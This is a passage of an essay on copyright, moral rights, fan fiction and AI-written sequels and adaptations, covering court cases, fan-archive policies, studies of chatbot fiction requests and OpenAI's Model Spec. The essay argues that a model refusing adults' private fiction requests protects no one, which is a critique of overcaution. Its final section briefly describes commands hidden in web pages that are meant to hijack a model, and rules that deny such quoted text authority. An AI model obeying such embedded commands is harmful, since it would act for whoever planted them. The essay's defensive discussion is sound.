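Pelham's case did not involve AI, but dropping the question of intention matters for machine output. The legal blog TechnoLlama gives the example of a picture of Superman as painted by Caspar David Friedrich, the German Romantic. Anyone who knows the red cape and S-shield would see the tribute, so it wouldn't matter that an image model can't intend one. The blog also notes that concealed copying is not pastiche, and that generic fantasy art isn't in dialogue with anything in particular. EU law also forbids any exception that conflicts with the normal market for the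 original. That last limit looks serious for continuations. A new chapter in the manner of a living novelist might count as a tribute, but if thousands of readers took machine-made chapters in place of her next book, a court would have good reason to refuse the exception. It also isn't obvious that a sequel that only continues the plot is in dialogue with anything.

### What a creator keeps after a sale

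Creators often sell their copyright, or never own it because they made the work as employees. Many countries still give them a *right of integrity*. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to any "distortion, mutilation or other modification" of a work that would harm their honour or reputation, even after they have transferred their economic rights. In most countries this right outlives the author and lasts at least as long as the copyright. Some, including Britain and Canada, let authors waive it by contract, and studios and publishers ask them to.

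The most famous case upholding the right is a French one about John Huston's crime film *The Asphalt Jungle* (1950). Turner Entertainment, which had acquired the film, made a colour version that the television channel La Cinq planned to show in 1988. Huston, who had spoken out against colourisation, had died the year before, but his children sued, along with his co-writer, Ben Maddow. Under American law they had no case, because the studio counted as the film's author. But in 1991 France's highest civil court held that the people who create a work can defend its integrity in France, wherever it was first released, and in 1994 a court at Versailles ruled against Turner and the channel. The colour version had the same events and dialogue as the original, so in France a creator's idea of faithfulness can cover a film's look and tone as well as its story.

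The United States joined the convention in 1989, but its federal right of integrity covers only certain paintings, drawings, sculptures, prints and photographs. Novelists and film-makers there mostly have to negotiate for the same protection. Denmark's copyright act, by contrast, forbids changes that offend cultural interests even after a work's copyright has expired, so in theory it still protects Andersen's "The Little Mermaid".

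### When a model writes the sequel

American judges have ruled several times on whether companies may train models on protected works, with mixed results. A law professor's July tally (Contreras, 2026) records that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Meta also won on fair use, although the judge thought such training would usually not qualify and blamed the result on the authors' poor lawyering. *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, notes that neither lawsuit included a complaint about the models' output, which is what matters to someone who wants a new last chapter.

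Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan took up that question on 27 October 2025, in the authors' combined lawsuit against OpenAI. He considered two pieces ChatGPT had written about George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for "A Dance with Shadows", ChatGPT's alternative sequel to the second book in the series. The test was whether a "more discerning observer" would find them substantially similar to Martin's books. *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*, by the law firm Saul Ewing, explains this as a stricter version of the usual test, for works that mix protected material with stock elements that anyone may use.

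According to Loeb & Loeb (2025), Stein thought the summary conveyed "the overall tone and feel of the original work" by repeating its plot, characters and themes. A jury could also find the sequel outline too similar because it borrowed the setting, plot and characters. Stein had earlier ruled for OpenAI over summaries of newspaper articles, since those repeated facts that nobody owns and differed from the articles in style, tone and length.

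In October 2025, Judge Stein only refused to dismiss the claim. He did not find that either text infringed Martin's copyright, and he left fair use for later. Even so, Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, called the ruling an assault on the rule that copyright protects expression, not ideas, because Wikipedia is full of similar plot summaries. He has a point about the summary, since people need to be able to tell one another what happens in a novel, and reading a page about *A Game of Thrones* doesn't give anyone the experience of reading the book. Martin has a stronger case over the outline, since an author expects to write or license the next book in a series.

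The features Stein compared are close to the ones readers use to judge an adaptation. A chatbot that captures Martin's setting, characters and tone does what a fan asked for, but it also gives Martin's lawyers stronger evidence than a clumsy imitation would.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. Unions for actors and screenwriters backed the authors and publishers, while library associations backed OpenAI. Stein had not ruled as of 11 November.

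The other big American dispute is about characters. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports the studios' claims that Midjourney copied their characters in training and also distributes copies of them to subscribers. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Midjourney answers that its product is an instrument for users' own expression and makes pictures only at their direction. This argument fits a subscriber who asks for Darth Vader at the beach, but it is less convincing for an example in the studios' complaint, where a request for a "superhero fight scene" allegedly produced Spider-Man even though the user hadn't named him.

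The court in Los Angeles has so far ruled mostly on evidence. Midjourney wanted to know how the studios use AI themselves, and which of their prompts had failed to produce anything they could use in the complaint, since those failures might have shown how hard a user has to work to get a protected character. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that on 15 June 2026 a magistrate judge let the studios keep those prompts private but ordered them to produce some data about their own use of AI. On 29 September the court approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and behind its video model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

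By mid-October the court had not decided Midjourney's July motion on contributory infringement, or liability for helping others to infringe. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports the company's argument that a service isn't liable just because some customers misuse it. The company relies on a March Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet providers. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that deliberately promotes infringement. The motion covers only the contributory claim, so the case would continue even if Midjourney won the motion.

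Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, doubts that a raw output should count as infringement. A user may change it before doing anything with it, and the law doesn't hold a painter liable for an unfinished picture. This argument gives some support to people who experiment at home, but little to a company that sells generated images to subscribers.

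In February 2024 China's Guangzhou Internet Court found that a website's image generator had infringed the rights in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It awarded only 10,000 yuan and ordered the site to stop ordinary prompts from producing images of him. Rights holders can also get some of what they want without going to court, by licensing characters to an AI company or persuading it to block them.

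### When the owner and the creator disagree

The studios suing Midjourney own Darth Vader and Spider-Man but didn't create them. Owners and creators can want different things for a story, and two recent disputes over AI were between an owner and a creator.

*Raanjhanaa*, a Hindi film from 2013, ends with its hero Kundan dying in hospital after he is shot at a public rally. On 1 August 2025 the studio Eros put the film back in cinemas under its Tamil title, *Ambikapathy*, with an AI-made ending in which he survives. Aanand L. Rai, who directed and co-produced the film, said that Eros did not consult him and that he found out from social media, according to Outlook India's *Raanjhanaa Re-Release*. He planned to ask the studio to take his name off the new version.

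South First's *Anand L Rai upset over AI ending in Tamil version of ‘Raanjhanaa’* reports that Eros called the new ending "a creative reimagining, not a replacement". Eros also insisted that the ending was optional and clearly marked, according to Homegrown's *The Death Of Creative Autonomy?* Like Rai, Dhanush, who plays Kundan, was unhappy with the change. In a letter quoted in The Hollywood Reporter India's *Dhanush Criticises Altered 'Raanjhanaa' Climax*, he wrote that it had "stripped the film of its very soul" and that the producers had gone ahead despite his "clear objection". Eros denied receiving any formal objection from him, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Raanjhanaa': Eros Says 'No Formal Objection' Was Communicated By Dhanush's Team* (2025).

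Eros is right that the 2013 film still exists, and Bazin similarly argued that a bad film can't hurt a good novel. But a film of a novel is plainly a separate work, whereas *Ambikapathy* consists almost entirely of Rai's scenes and Dhanush's performance, under a title the film already had. A viewer who first meets the story there could reasonably think Rai wanted Kundan to live. This comes much closer to the harm Article 6bis describes than an outsider's new version would.

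Rai also said that the change violated the trust of the film's fans, but this claim was weaker, because many of them celebrated when the news broke. Open Magazine's *Raanjhanaa's AI re-release ignites debate over creative rights* quotes one popular comment, "My Kundan is alive." Rai's authority about what he had meant by the death didn't entitle him to speak for everyone who had cried over it.

Indian copyright law has a right of integrity, but it names a film's producer as the author, so a director must rely mainly on the contract. Rai seems to have drawn the same conclusion. He said in The Week's *Eros responds to Aanand L Rai's statement* (2025) that he had learned to be very careful about what he signs, and in The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'* he called for a consent clause in film contracts. Before AI, nobody needed this protection in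 writing, because a studio that wanted Kundan to wake up had to film Dhanush again, and Dhanush could refuse. Rai said that when they made the film, they had no idea a studio could do this without the actors.

Loryn Brantz had less to rely on than Rai. BuzzFeed owns the Good Advice Cupcake, a cartoon character also called Cuppy, which Brantz invented while working there. In late May 2026 Amazon MGM Studios announced a group of animated series made with the help of generative AI, including BuzzFeed's *Cupcake & Friends*. Miles Klee reported in WIRED on 29 May that BuzzFeed had licensed the character without Brantz's consent (*Amazon Is Making an AI-Animated ‘Good Advice Cupcake’ TV Show*).

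In Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*, Brantz says that BuzzFeed repeatedly assured her it would do nothing with Cuppy without her input, but gave her no legal options and told her she would never need them. She also says she pleaded with its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, who tried to get her to sign a confidentiality agreement. BuzzFeed replies that it would have loved to have her on the project, that people would do the writing and animation with AI as a tool, and that her opposition to AI can't decide what it does with property it owns. BuzzFeed is very probably right about the law. But if Brantz's account is accurate, it also broke its word, and people can have obligations to one another that aren't in any contract.

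Brantz objected to the method, and to losing a character she had based on her own personality, which BuzzFeed had turned into a "soulless AI puppet". She was reacting to an announcement, so her complaint was not that the series got the character wrong. No amount of care with the scripts would answer her objection, because a model that caught Cuppy's way of talking more exactly would be copying more of Brantz.

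Creators sometimes win such quarrels without any legal right. In March 2026 Kyra Kupetsky quit *Chikn Nuggit*, another popular BuzzFeed web series, because the company was going to require the show "to be fed into AI for a project". Kupetsky said the makers had no control over the decision. Eleven days later The Daily Dot's *Bullying works* (2026) reported, on Kupetsky's word, that BuzzFeed would not force the series to use AI. Public pressure probably caused the reversal, as the headline suggests. Such pressure is unreliable protection because it depends on how many fans a creator has and whether they are angry at the time.

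### Wishes the law does not enforce

Most requests to a model never lead to a court case. For example, someone might ask for a story about a living novelist's characters, read it and delete it. Should the model decline if the novelist has said publicly that she doesn't want people to write such stories?

There are decent reasons to care what an author thinks. People ordinarily take some account of what others mind, even when nobody could sue them over it. A writer may have drawn on a dead brother or a bad marriage for a character who looks like public property to everyone else. Her reputation may suffer if a fake chapter circulates under her name. She also knows things about the story that no reader does, such as the endings she tried and discarded.

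A clear label, though, removes most of the danger to the author's reputation, and a story that stays on one person's phone hardly threatens it. Her knowledge is a reason to look up what she has said about a character before inventing something, as a reader might with Rowling on Dumbledore, but it doesn't give her authority over what other people may imagine. The argument from knowledge also doesn't apply to an owner who didn't write the work, such as SunTrust Bank, which knew no more about Scarlett O'Hara than a careful reader did.

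Critics also can't be expected to ask permission, because the people they criticise would often refuse. Pat Conroy, a Southern novelist who negotiated with Mitchell's estate over an authorised sequel, said its representatives wanted him to keep out homosexuality and sex between the races. Randall's novel included both, and could hardly have made its point about Mitchell's South without them. A model that deferred to the estate would refuse to help with the kind of book that the court in Atlanta allowed.

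A model that defers to an estate may not be deferring to the author. Margaret Mitchell never wanted to write a sequel to *Gone with the Wind*, but her heirs commissioned one, *Scarlett*, which came out in 1991, more than forty years after her death. Arthur Conan Doyle was more permissive than his estate. When the actor William Gillette was writing a play about Sherlock Holmes and asked by telegram whether he could marry the detective off, Doyle replied that he could marry him, murder him or do whatever he liked with him. A century later, in 2020, Doyle's estate sued over the film *Enola Holmes*, arguing that Holmes showed warm feelings and some respect for women only in the last stories, which were still under American copyright. The case ended within months without a ruling.

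Living authors also disagree with one another. Their fan fiction policies are the closest thing to a record of what writers want when strangers continue their stories.

| Author | Stated position on fan fiction |
|---|---|
| Anne Rice | Announced in 2000 that she did not allow it and found the thought upsetting; by 2012 she had softened to "live and let live" |
| George R. R. Martin | Argued against it at length in 2010, comparing his characters to his children |
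| J. K. Rowling | Said through her agent in 2004 that she was flattered, provided that nobody sold the stories or made them obscene |
| Naomi Novik | Writes it herself, and helped to found the nonprofit that runs Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site |

A company that set one policy for all authors would have to overrule some of these people. Following each author's own policy would be fairer, but most authors have never published one, and Rice's changed. The permissive policies also date from a time when fans had to write the stories themselves. Someone who was touched in 2004 that teenagers were writing Hogwarts stories may feel differently about a program that can produce ten thousand of them in a morning, so welcoming fan fiction is only weak evidence that an author would welcome AI-generated stories.

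Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* explains that fan writers may hold copyright in whatever they add to a borrowed world, and that in Canada they might also claim a right of integrity against AI companies that train on their stories. Many fan writers were furious to learn of such training. But the article also cites a commenter on the nonprofit's own forum, who pointed out that fan writers and AI systems both build on other people's work without asking, and that stricter enforcement could hurt fan fiction. This is awkward for anyone who writes about Martin's characters against his wishes but doesn't want models to use their own.

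An unenforceable wish seems to carry the most weight when it comes from the person who made the work and concerns a version that the public could mistake for theirs. Rai's objection to the new *Raanjhanaa* meets both conditions, so a tool asked to help with such a re-release would have good reason to raise it, even if the studio has the legal right to make it. The wish carries much less weight against a private story, and less still against a critic. If a reader asks for a happier ending to one of Martin's novels to cheer herself up, a model could mention that Martin dislikes this sort of thing, but it would be hard to say whom a refusal protects.

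## How far should the user's own wishes decide?

People ask chatbots for a great deal of fiction, and much of it, like a happier ending to a Martin novel, uses characters that somebody else invented. It seems natural to give users what they ask for, since they are the ones who will read it. That argument is weaker when other people read the story too, and many fans think it fails altogether when somebody charges for it.

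### What people ask for

AI companies can see what their users request but publish little about it. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, instead used a public collection of conversations. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, gathered these between April 2023 and May 2024 by running two free chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and asking users to let it publish what they typed. Gupta and colleagues took the 573,453 conversations in English and had a newer OpenAI model sort them by whether the user wanted fiction. They checked the results against a sample of 300 conversations they labelled by hand. According to their labels, 97% of the conversations the model classified as fiction were fiction, and the model identified 94% of the fiction in the sample.

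Fiction made up 34% of the conversations, on a broad definition that includes role-play and "what if" questions about existing characters. Fan fiction accounted for 49% of the fiction conversations, and sexually explicit material for 27%. But 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of these conversations. The most prolific user began nearly the same story about *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a horror video game set in a school, thousands of times over several months. Counting only one conversation per user lowers fiction's share to 7.1%, which is a better guide to what a typical user wanted, though the 34% figure better describes what the chatbots wrote.

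The sample is also old and unusual. It stops in May 2024, and the replies averaged 385 words, while the average *Harry Potter* fan story runs to about 20,000. Someone who wanted a new final volume could hardly have got it from these chatbots, so the data can't show how many people would ask for one now. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models, and anyone could use them without an account or payment. That probably attracted technically minded users, people in countries without ChatGPT, and people who wanted to test what the models would write. Users also had to accept that strangers might read their conversations, which must have put some people off. The data are therefore good evidence that certain habits exist, but not of how common they are.

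The individual requests are better evidence about faithfulness than the totals. Half of the opening prompts for fiction were at least 103 words long, so many users knew in some detail what they wanted. One asked for a scene from the video game *Persona 4* in which two of its heroes, Naoto and Kanji, turn out to be evil, devoted to each other and dressed in new outfits. The user had asked for a complete reversal of the characters and hadn't mentioned the setting, but the reply accurately placed them in the food court where the game's heroes meet, with the right friends around them.

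Other fans are strict about character. *AI Generated Content*, an article on the fan-culture wiki Fanlore, quotes a fan writer who had ChatGPT write a tea-shop date for Eren and Levi, from the Japanese series *Attack on Titan*. ChatGPT made Eren the tea expert and Levi "more of a coffee drinker". The writer sent the story back because Levi is well known among fans for his love of tea. The writer didn't mind that the date never happened in the series, but insisted that Levi stay in character.

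Some users do not seem to want a single version of a story. Gupta and colleagues found that people with at least two fiction conversations repeated or nearly repeated an earlier prompt about 42% of the time, and the ten heaviest users did so 85% of the time. Some may have been trying again because they were dissatisfied, but Gupta and colleagues think that many enjoyed getting the same story with a different ending each time. The *Doki Doki* user often broke off mid-dialogue so that the chatbot had to finish the scene, and sometimes pasted part of a reply into the next prompt, presumably because they liked it. It would be odd to ask which of the several thousand versions was the faithful continuation.

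Borrowed characters are also common on Character.AI, where users build chatbots that play a character for other users to talk to. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about 2.1 million English greetings, the characters' opening messages, between July 2024 and January 2025. They looked for names from existing works and celebrity fandoms. A strict count, which needed a name of two or more words or at least two separate names, linked 25.5% of the characters to an existing work or celebrity. A loose count, which needed only one match, linked 53.8%. The loose count includes some false matches because many people share a first name, but it also misses characters whose greetings contain no recognisable name. When human readers checked 30 such greetings, they linked half of them to an existing work or celebrity.

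This sample isn't representative either, because Lee and Joseph started from the users featured on the home page, moved outwards through the accounts they followed, and took at most five characters from each. But it does show how heavily some characters are used. The second most popular in the sample, Sukuna, a villain from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*, had 333 million chats. He greets users with "Bow down before me, you fool." With a character like this, two users' wishes may conflict. The user who wrote the greeting decided that Sukuna should be arrogant, as he is in the manga, but the next may want him to apologise and make dinner.

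### Why the reader might get the last word

Samuel Johnson was so shocked by Cordelia's death in *King Lear* that he avoided the last scenes for years, until he had to edit the play. Theatres of his time performed Nahum Tate's 1681 version, in which Cordelia lives and marries. Shakespeare's ending survived and returned to the stage in the nineteenth century. Someone who asks a model for a *Lear* in which Cordelia lives affects other people much less than Tate did, because nobody else has to watch the result. Readers have always imagined other endings, and it is hard to see why this should become wrong when a model helps write them.

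Private versions also remove one cause of quarrels over faithfulness. Nolan could cast only one Helen, so people who pictured her differently had to argue about his choice. Two readers using a chatbot can each have the Helen they imagine without having to persuade the other. A model that allowed only one Helen would needlessly bring the quarrel back.

Some readers also have needs that the published story doesn't meet. Lee and Joseph cite research on fan writers who give minor characters larger roles or add kinds of people the source work left out. Until recently, a reader who wanted such a story had to write it or hope somebody else would. Now she can ask a model for it, and she can judge better than a company whether the result is what she wanted.

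A user may still be a poor judge of what is good for her. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who described being "extremely addicted" to AI story generators and had just spent a whole week on them. This person evidently did not want to spend the week on the stories they kept asking for. The argument for user control also depends on the user being an adult. Lee and Joseph report estimates that more than half of Character.AI's users were 24 or younger, and that the average user spent over an hour a day there in October 2024. That month *The New York Times* reported a lawsuit that blamed the company for the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, who had spent his last weeks talking to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Whether the chatbot was true to Daenerys had no bearing on the boy's safety. In November 2025 the company barred minors from open-ended chat.

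Gupta and colleagues worry more broadly about the "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs a story and then reads it with no one else involved. They draw on the critic Mark McGurl, who thinks part of a novel's interest lies in "encountering the author's autonomy". An author can make a reader sit through Cordelia's death. A chatbot that aims to please will probably let her live if the reader asks, and the reader then never finds out what Cordelia's death might have meant to them. Gupta and colleagues also fear for the conversations people have about books, since a story made for one reader gives that reader nothing to discuss with anyone else.

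This objection has some force. Johnson hated Cordelia's death, but he went on thinking about it for years, which he might not have done with a *Lear* made to his taste. But the objection is strongest against a reader who has given up everything else, and Gupta and colleagues say they don't know whether their users are like that. Some may have been friends sharing a keyboard, or people preparing a role-playing game. The *Persona 4* fan had presumably played *Persona 4*, which other people made and plenty of people can discuss. And even if private stories do make some readers lonelier, the objection is about the reader's own good. It might justify a model in suggesting the original or offering a plot less tailored to the reader's wishes, but it is a weak reason to refuse an adult who has heard the suggestion and still wants Cordelia alive.

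### The reader who wouldn't wait

Authors can feel a loss of control even when a reader never shares what the AI writes. In April 2025 a fan fiction writer complained on Reddit that one of her most devoted readers had been putting each new chapter of her story into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one early. She had been publishing the long story in instalments every two weeks, for years, while managing graduate school and a part-time internship. In the post, which Gupta and colleagues quote, she wrote that "it hurt my chest" and called the AI "insulting and violating".

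The author didn't complain that ChatGPT had got her characters wrong, and a better imitation might well have hurt more. She probably objected in part because her chapters had been copied into a company's product without her permission. But a serial also depends on waiting. Readers wonder for two weeks what will happen, and then they all find out from the author. This reader came to each real chapter with a machine's guess already in mind, much as Hutcheon could never get back the orc she had imagined before she saw the film. The author therefore lost some of her influence over how her story reached a person who loved it.

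But readers of serials have always guessed at the next instalment, and some have written their guesses down. If this reader had spent a weekend writing her own chapter 41, the author might have been flattered that someone was reading so closely. The same guess from ChatGPT took a few seconds and seemed to show only impatience. It is reasonable to mind impatience in a friend or a fan, but it is less clear that the author has a right to stop her from generating the chapter, since she still read the real ones when they came out.

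A model would also have difficulty acting on the author's wishes here, because a chapter pasted into a chat with the words "write the next one" could come from an impatient reader or from the author herself, who is stuck. If the model refused everyone, it would refuse her too. It could reasonably consider anything the user says about where the chapter came from, and if the user mentions that the author has asked people not to do this, the model could say that the author has a point. Beyond that, the decision belongs mostly to the reader, who knows the author and could ask her.

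Lee and Joseph summarise a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues of AI that personalises finished stories for each reader. Some authors feared that the changes would lose their intentions, while others were open to them if their audience enjoyed the result more. An author who is open to changes could say which ones she accepts, for example that the dog may live but the murderer must stay the same. That would guide a model much better than a general rule about respecting authors, but it wouldn't help with authors who haven't been asked.

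### When other people read it

Fans who tolerate private experiments often object when the results appear where other people read. The dispute became public in May 2023 at the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the nonprofit that runs Archive of Our Own (AO3). The OTW had circulated part of an interview in which its head of legal affairs talked cheerfully about the benefits of training AI on fan fiction. According to Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?*, it deleted the excerpt and apologised after fans protested. In *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, the OTW then said that it had taken steps to limit the mass copying of stories from AO3 and that it thought authors should be able to opt out of AI training. But its terms did not prohibit fan works made wholly or partly with AI, and if fans were using AI to make them, it considered those works "within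 our mandate to preserve".

This follows from the reason AO3 exists. Its *Terms of Service FAQ* explains that fans founded it partly because commercial sites kept welcoming fan works while the sites were growing and then removing them. An archive with that history has good reason to be wary of deciding which stories count. Many of the fans who commented on the announcement thought AO3 had missed the point of its own name. "A computer is not a fan", one wrote. Another said she cared more about who had written a story than about how quickly it came out or how funny the idea was. For readers like her, a story on AO3 is partly a message from somebody who loves the same series, and large numbers of machine-made stories make those messages harder to find, even if every machine-made story gets the characters right.

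Other commenters defended the policy by arguing that nobody can reliably tell AI text from human text, so a ban would catch innocent writers and teach the rest to hide what they had done. False accusations do happen. Fanlore records that in 2023 a bot left comments on thousands of AO3 stories claiming that AI had written them. Some opponents answered that they didn't want detection, only a rule and a box to tick, because they assumed most people would be honest. AO3 already bans plagiarism without checking stories before they are posted, so it doesn't seem to require perfect enforcement of its other rules. But anyone can show plagiarism by comparing two texts, and a writer falsely accused of using AI has no such way to clear her name.

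Later in 2023, in a notice about a US Copyright Office consultation, OTW said the office's decisions could affect OTW's approach to AI-generated works. The 2023 statement was still on its site in August 2026, and AO3's *Content Policy* (2026), in force since November 2024, has no clause on AI.

Some other archives ban AI-made fan works, including SquidgeWorld, a smaller archive, and the Silmarillion Writers' Guild, which is for fans of J. R. R. Tolkien. Felagund and Grundy explain in *Fandom Draws the Line* that the guild's moderators objected because AI companies train on people's work without permission and keep the profits, which breaks fandom's customs of asking first and not making money. Pixiv, a Japanese art site, requires a label on AI-made works and lets users hide them. Labels seem the best of these arrangements for a large site with divided readers, because fans who care whether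 a person wrote a story can avoid AI-made ones. But labels depend on people feeling able to use them. Ellipsus, which makes a writing tool, thinks hostility in fan communities is pushing people to hide their use of AI, filling some parts of fandom with unlabelled stories.

A user's private preference for one kind of story becomes a problem for strangers when she posts the results. She can still decide what happens in her version, but other people should be able to judge for themselves whether it matters how she made it. A truthful label lets them do that and takes her very little effort.

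### A new Doctor

In 2026 a fan project called The Unmade Season went further and put a whole *Doctor Who* episode on YouTube. The long-running BBC series follows a time traveller who "regenerates" into a new body whenever the lead actor leaves, so its canon easily allows a new hero. The 55-minute episode, "The Curse of Kilmorag", opens with an imitation of David Tennant's face and voice, and his Doctor then turns into a new one, whom the project calls John Warr. According to Doctor Who TV's *Doctor Who Fan ‘Reboot’ Blows Up Online as AI Controversy Intensifies*, Thomas Vittlowe wrote the script himself, spent two months on production and used AI models to generate most of the footage. The episode had nearly 400,000 views within days.

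Fans disagreed sharply about the episode. Some praised the writing and the ambition, and some people who distrust generative AI admitted they had enjoyed it. Critics objected to the artificial performances and the use of actors' likenesses. Vittlowe said several people had threatened his life by email, one for "creating AI slop". Little of the reported criticism concerned whether the new Doctor behaved like the Doctor. As with the Grok *Odyssey*, the audience mostly judged how the work was made, and here it also judged whose likeness Vittlowe had used.

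In *Doctor Who content creator Babelcolour defends use of AI* (Griffin, 2026), Stuart Humphryes, who is making another *Doctor Who* fan film with AI, gives the usual defence that a tool "performs the bidding of the tool operator". This fits Vittlowe's script very well, since he wrote it, but fits the footage less well, because the video models, such as Grok Imagine, had to fill in whatever he left open. A fan's wishes can settle what happens to the Doctor in a fan story, but the defence doesn't address Tennant's own interest in what his face and voice appear to do in front of 400,000 people. Private use wouldn't remove that interest entirely, but far fewer people would see the result.

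The BBC, which owns the series, may be less hostile to AI-generated episodes than some fans are. Moss (2026), in *BBC director-general reveals he received a "pretty good" AI-generated Doctor Who episode*, reports that Matt Brittin, the director-general, described the episode this way at a television convention in September. The BBC was then inviting companies to pitch a new series for 2028 or 2029, which leaves a long gap that unofficial episodes could fill. Brittin's approval doesn't resolve the objections of fans who dislike synthetic actors, just as Eros's approval of a new ending didn't resolve Rai's.

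### When somebody charges for it

Vittlowe denies making a profit, saying that the visuals are expensive and that his supporters' money pays for the computing credits. Many viewers will find that fair. It would break the rules on AO3, which forbid any sign that somebody is asking for money or has received it, even for a good cause. Fan writers have kept to this for a long time, partly from fear of the rights holders and partly because they think of stories as gifts. When readers give money, they start to look like customers, and the people whose characters or faces are in the story start to wonder whether they should get some of it.

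A much cruder attempt to make money came when AO3 went offline after a security incident, from 29 October to 15 November 2026. The site holds about 18 million fan works, and some readers, close to panic, passed around folders of downloaded stories, often without asking the writers. Minkel (2026), in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*, describes a widening gap between readers who wanted the stories back and the writers, some of whom said they would delete their work when the site returned.

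During the AO3 outage, a site called ao3.life offered copies of AO3 stories, along with audiobooks read by an AI voice, with the first three minutes of each free. Its creator, who gave the name Ganesh, had used a swarm of AI agents to collect the texts and promised writers 91% of the profits. A writer who wanted a story taken down had to prove her identity by leaving a note on her AO3 profile, which she couldn't reach. Cole (2026) reports in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* that the site had more than 126,000 visitors and over 2,000 takedown requests in about a day. Ganesh sold about eleven audiobooks before apologising and closing the site.

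The site reproduced the stories exactly, but the writers still objected because they had given their work away to readers and a stranger was now charging for it without having asked them. If Ganesh had used a model to make each story longer or happier, the writers would have had a second complaint, about the changes, but the first would have been just as strong.

A reader who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot and asks it for a new chapter isn't selling anything, but the company is. Felagund and Grundy's objection to profit therefore applies to her story even if she never shows it to anyone. It is a serious objection to how the company trained its model and whom it paid. But giving her a worse chapter wouldn't compensate the writers, and running a free model on her own laptop wouldn't resolve the question of permission.

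## What do the companies' published rules tell a model to do?

The company that charges a reader for her new chapter has decided whose instructions its model should follow before she types anything. Some companies publish part of that decision in a *behaviour document*, a statement of how their models should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and has revised it several times since 2024. It contains very little about stories, but its general rules settle many disputes over adaptations, often for reasons unrelated to the story.

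### Faithful to the person asking

OpenAI published the latest major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that smarter models need to understand human intentions and values because instructions won't cover every situation. The company arranged its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises each value. Minimising harm includes keeping to firm safety limits and thinking about foreseeable consequences. Honesty covers what the model knows, what it has done and how sure it is. Supporting agency means helping people understand and choose for themselves. Care means paying attention to the people affected, following relevant social and professional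 norms, and doing work that people can rely on.

OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of its approach. It means faithfulness to the people giving the model instructions, whereas film critics use the word for faithfulness to the source. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should grasp what those people actually want and not just follow their words. If a user asks for "The Little Mermaid" on a space station, with a wedding at the end and no talk of souls, a model that writes exactly that is fully faithful in OpenAI's sense. Andersen would hardly recognise the story, but this kind of faithfulness doesn't cover his intentions because he isn't one of the people giving instructions.

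The value of care might give authors some standing, since a novelist who hates fan fiction is affected when somebody continues her book. Fan communities also have norms, but these conflict. AO3 accepts stories made with AI and the Silmarillion Writers' Guild doesn't, so a model would still have to decide whose norms count as "relevant social norms".

### Who outranks whom

A model also needs a rule for whose instructions to follow when two people want different things. The October 2025 version of the Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one (OpenAI, 2025).

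| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example from storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec | Nobody | Don't print the full text of a protected book |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | OpenAI | Stricter limits for a teenager's account |
| Developer | The business that built the app | OpenAI | "Keep every death in the play" |
| User | The person typing | OpenAI and the developer | "Let Cordelia live" |
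| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Anyone, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Whoever wrote the quoted text, file or web page | Not applicable | The source work |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a newsletter post comparing the new version with the old, found this ranking essentially unchanged.

OpenAI also writes some defaults of its own at the developer and user levels. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes these from root and system rules, which no developer or user can remove. Only an explicit instruction can override some defaults, such as telling the truth, while a hint can override guidelines on matters like tone.

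The bottom row matters most for adaptations. OpenAI denies authority to quoted text and attachments mainly to stop people from hijacking a model with commands hidden in a web page. Under the same rule, a novel pasted into a chat is only material to work on. If a fan writer puts a note above her chapter asking readers not to feed it to an AI, and a reader pastes in both, the model should treat the note as information about what she wants rather than an order. A user can give a text authority, for example by attaching a guide to a fictional world and telling the model to follow it. An author herself has authority over the model only if she is also the user or the developer.

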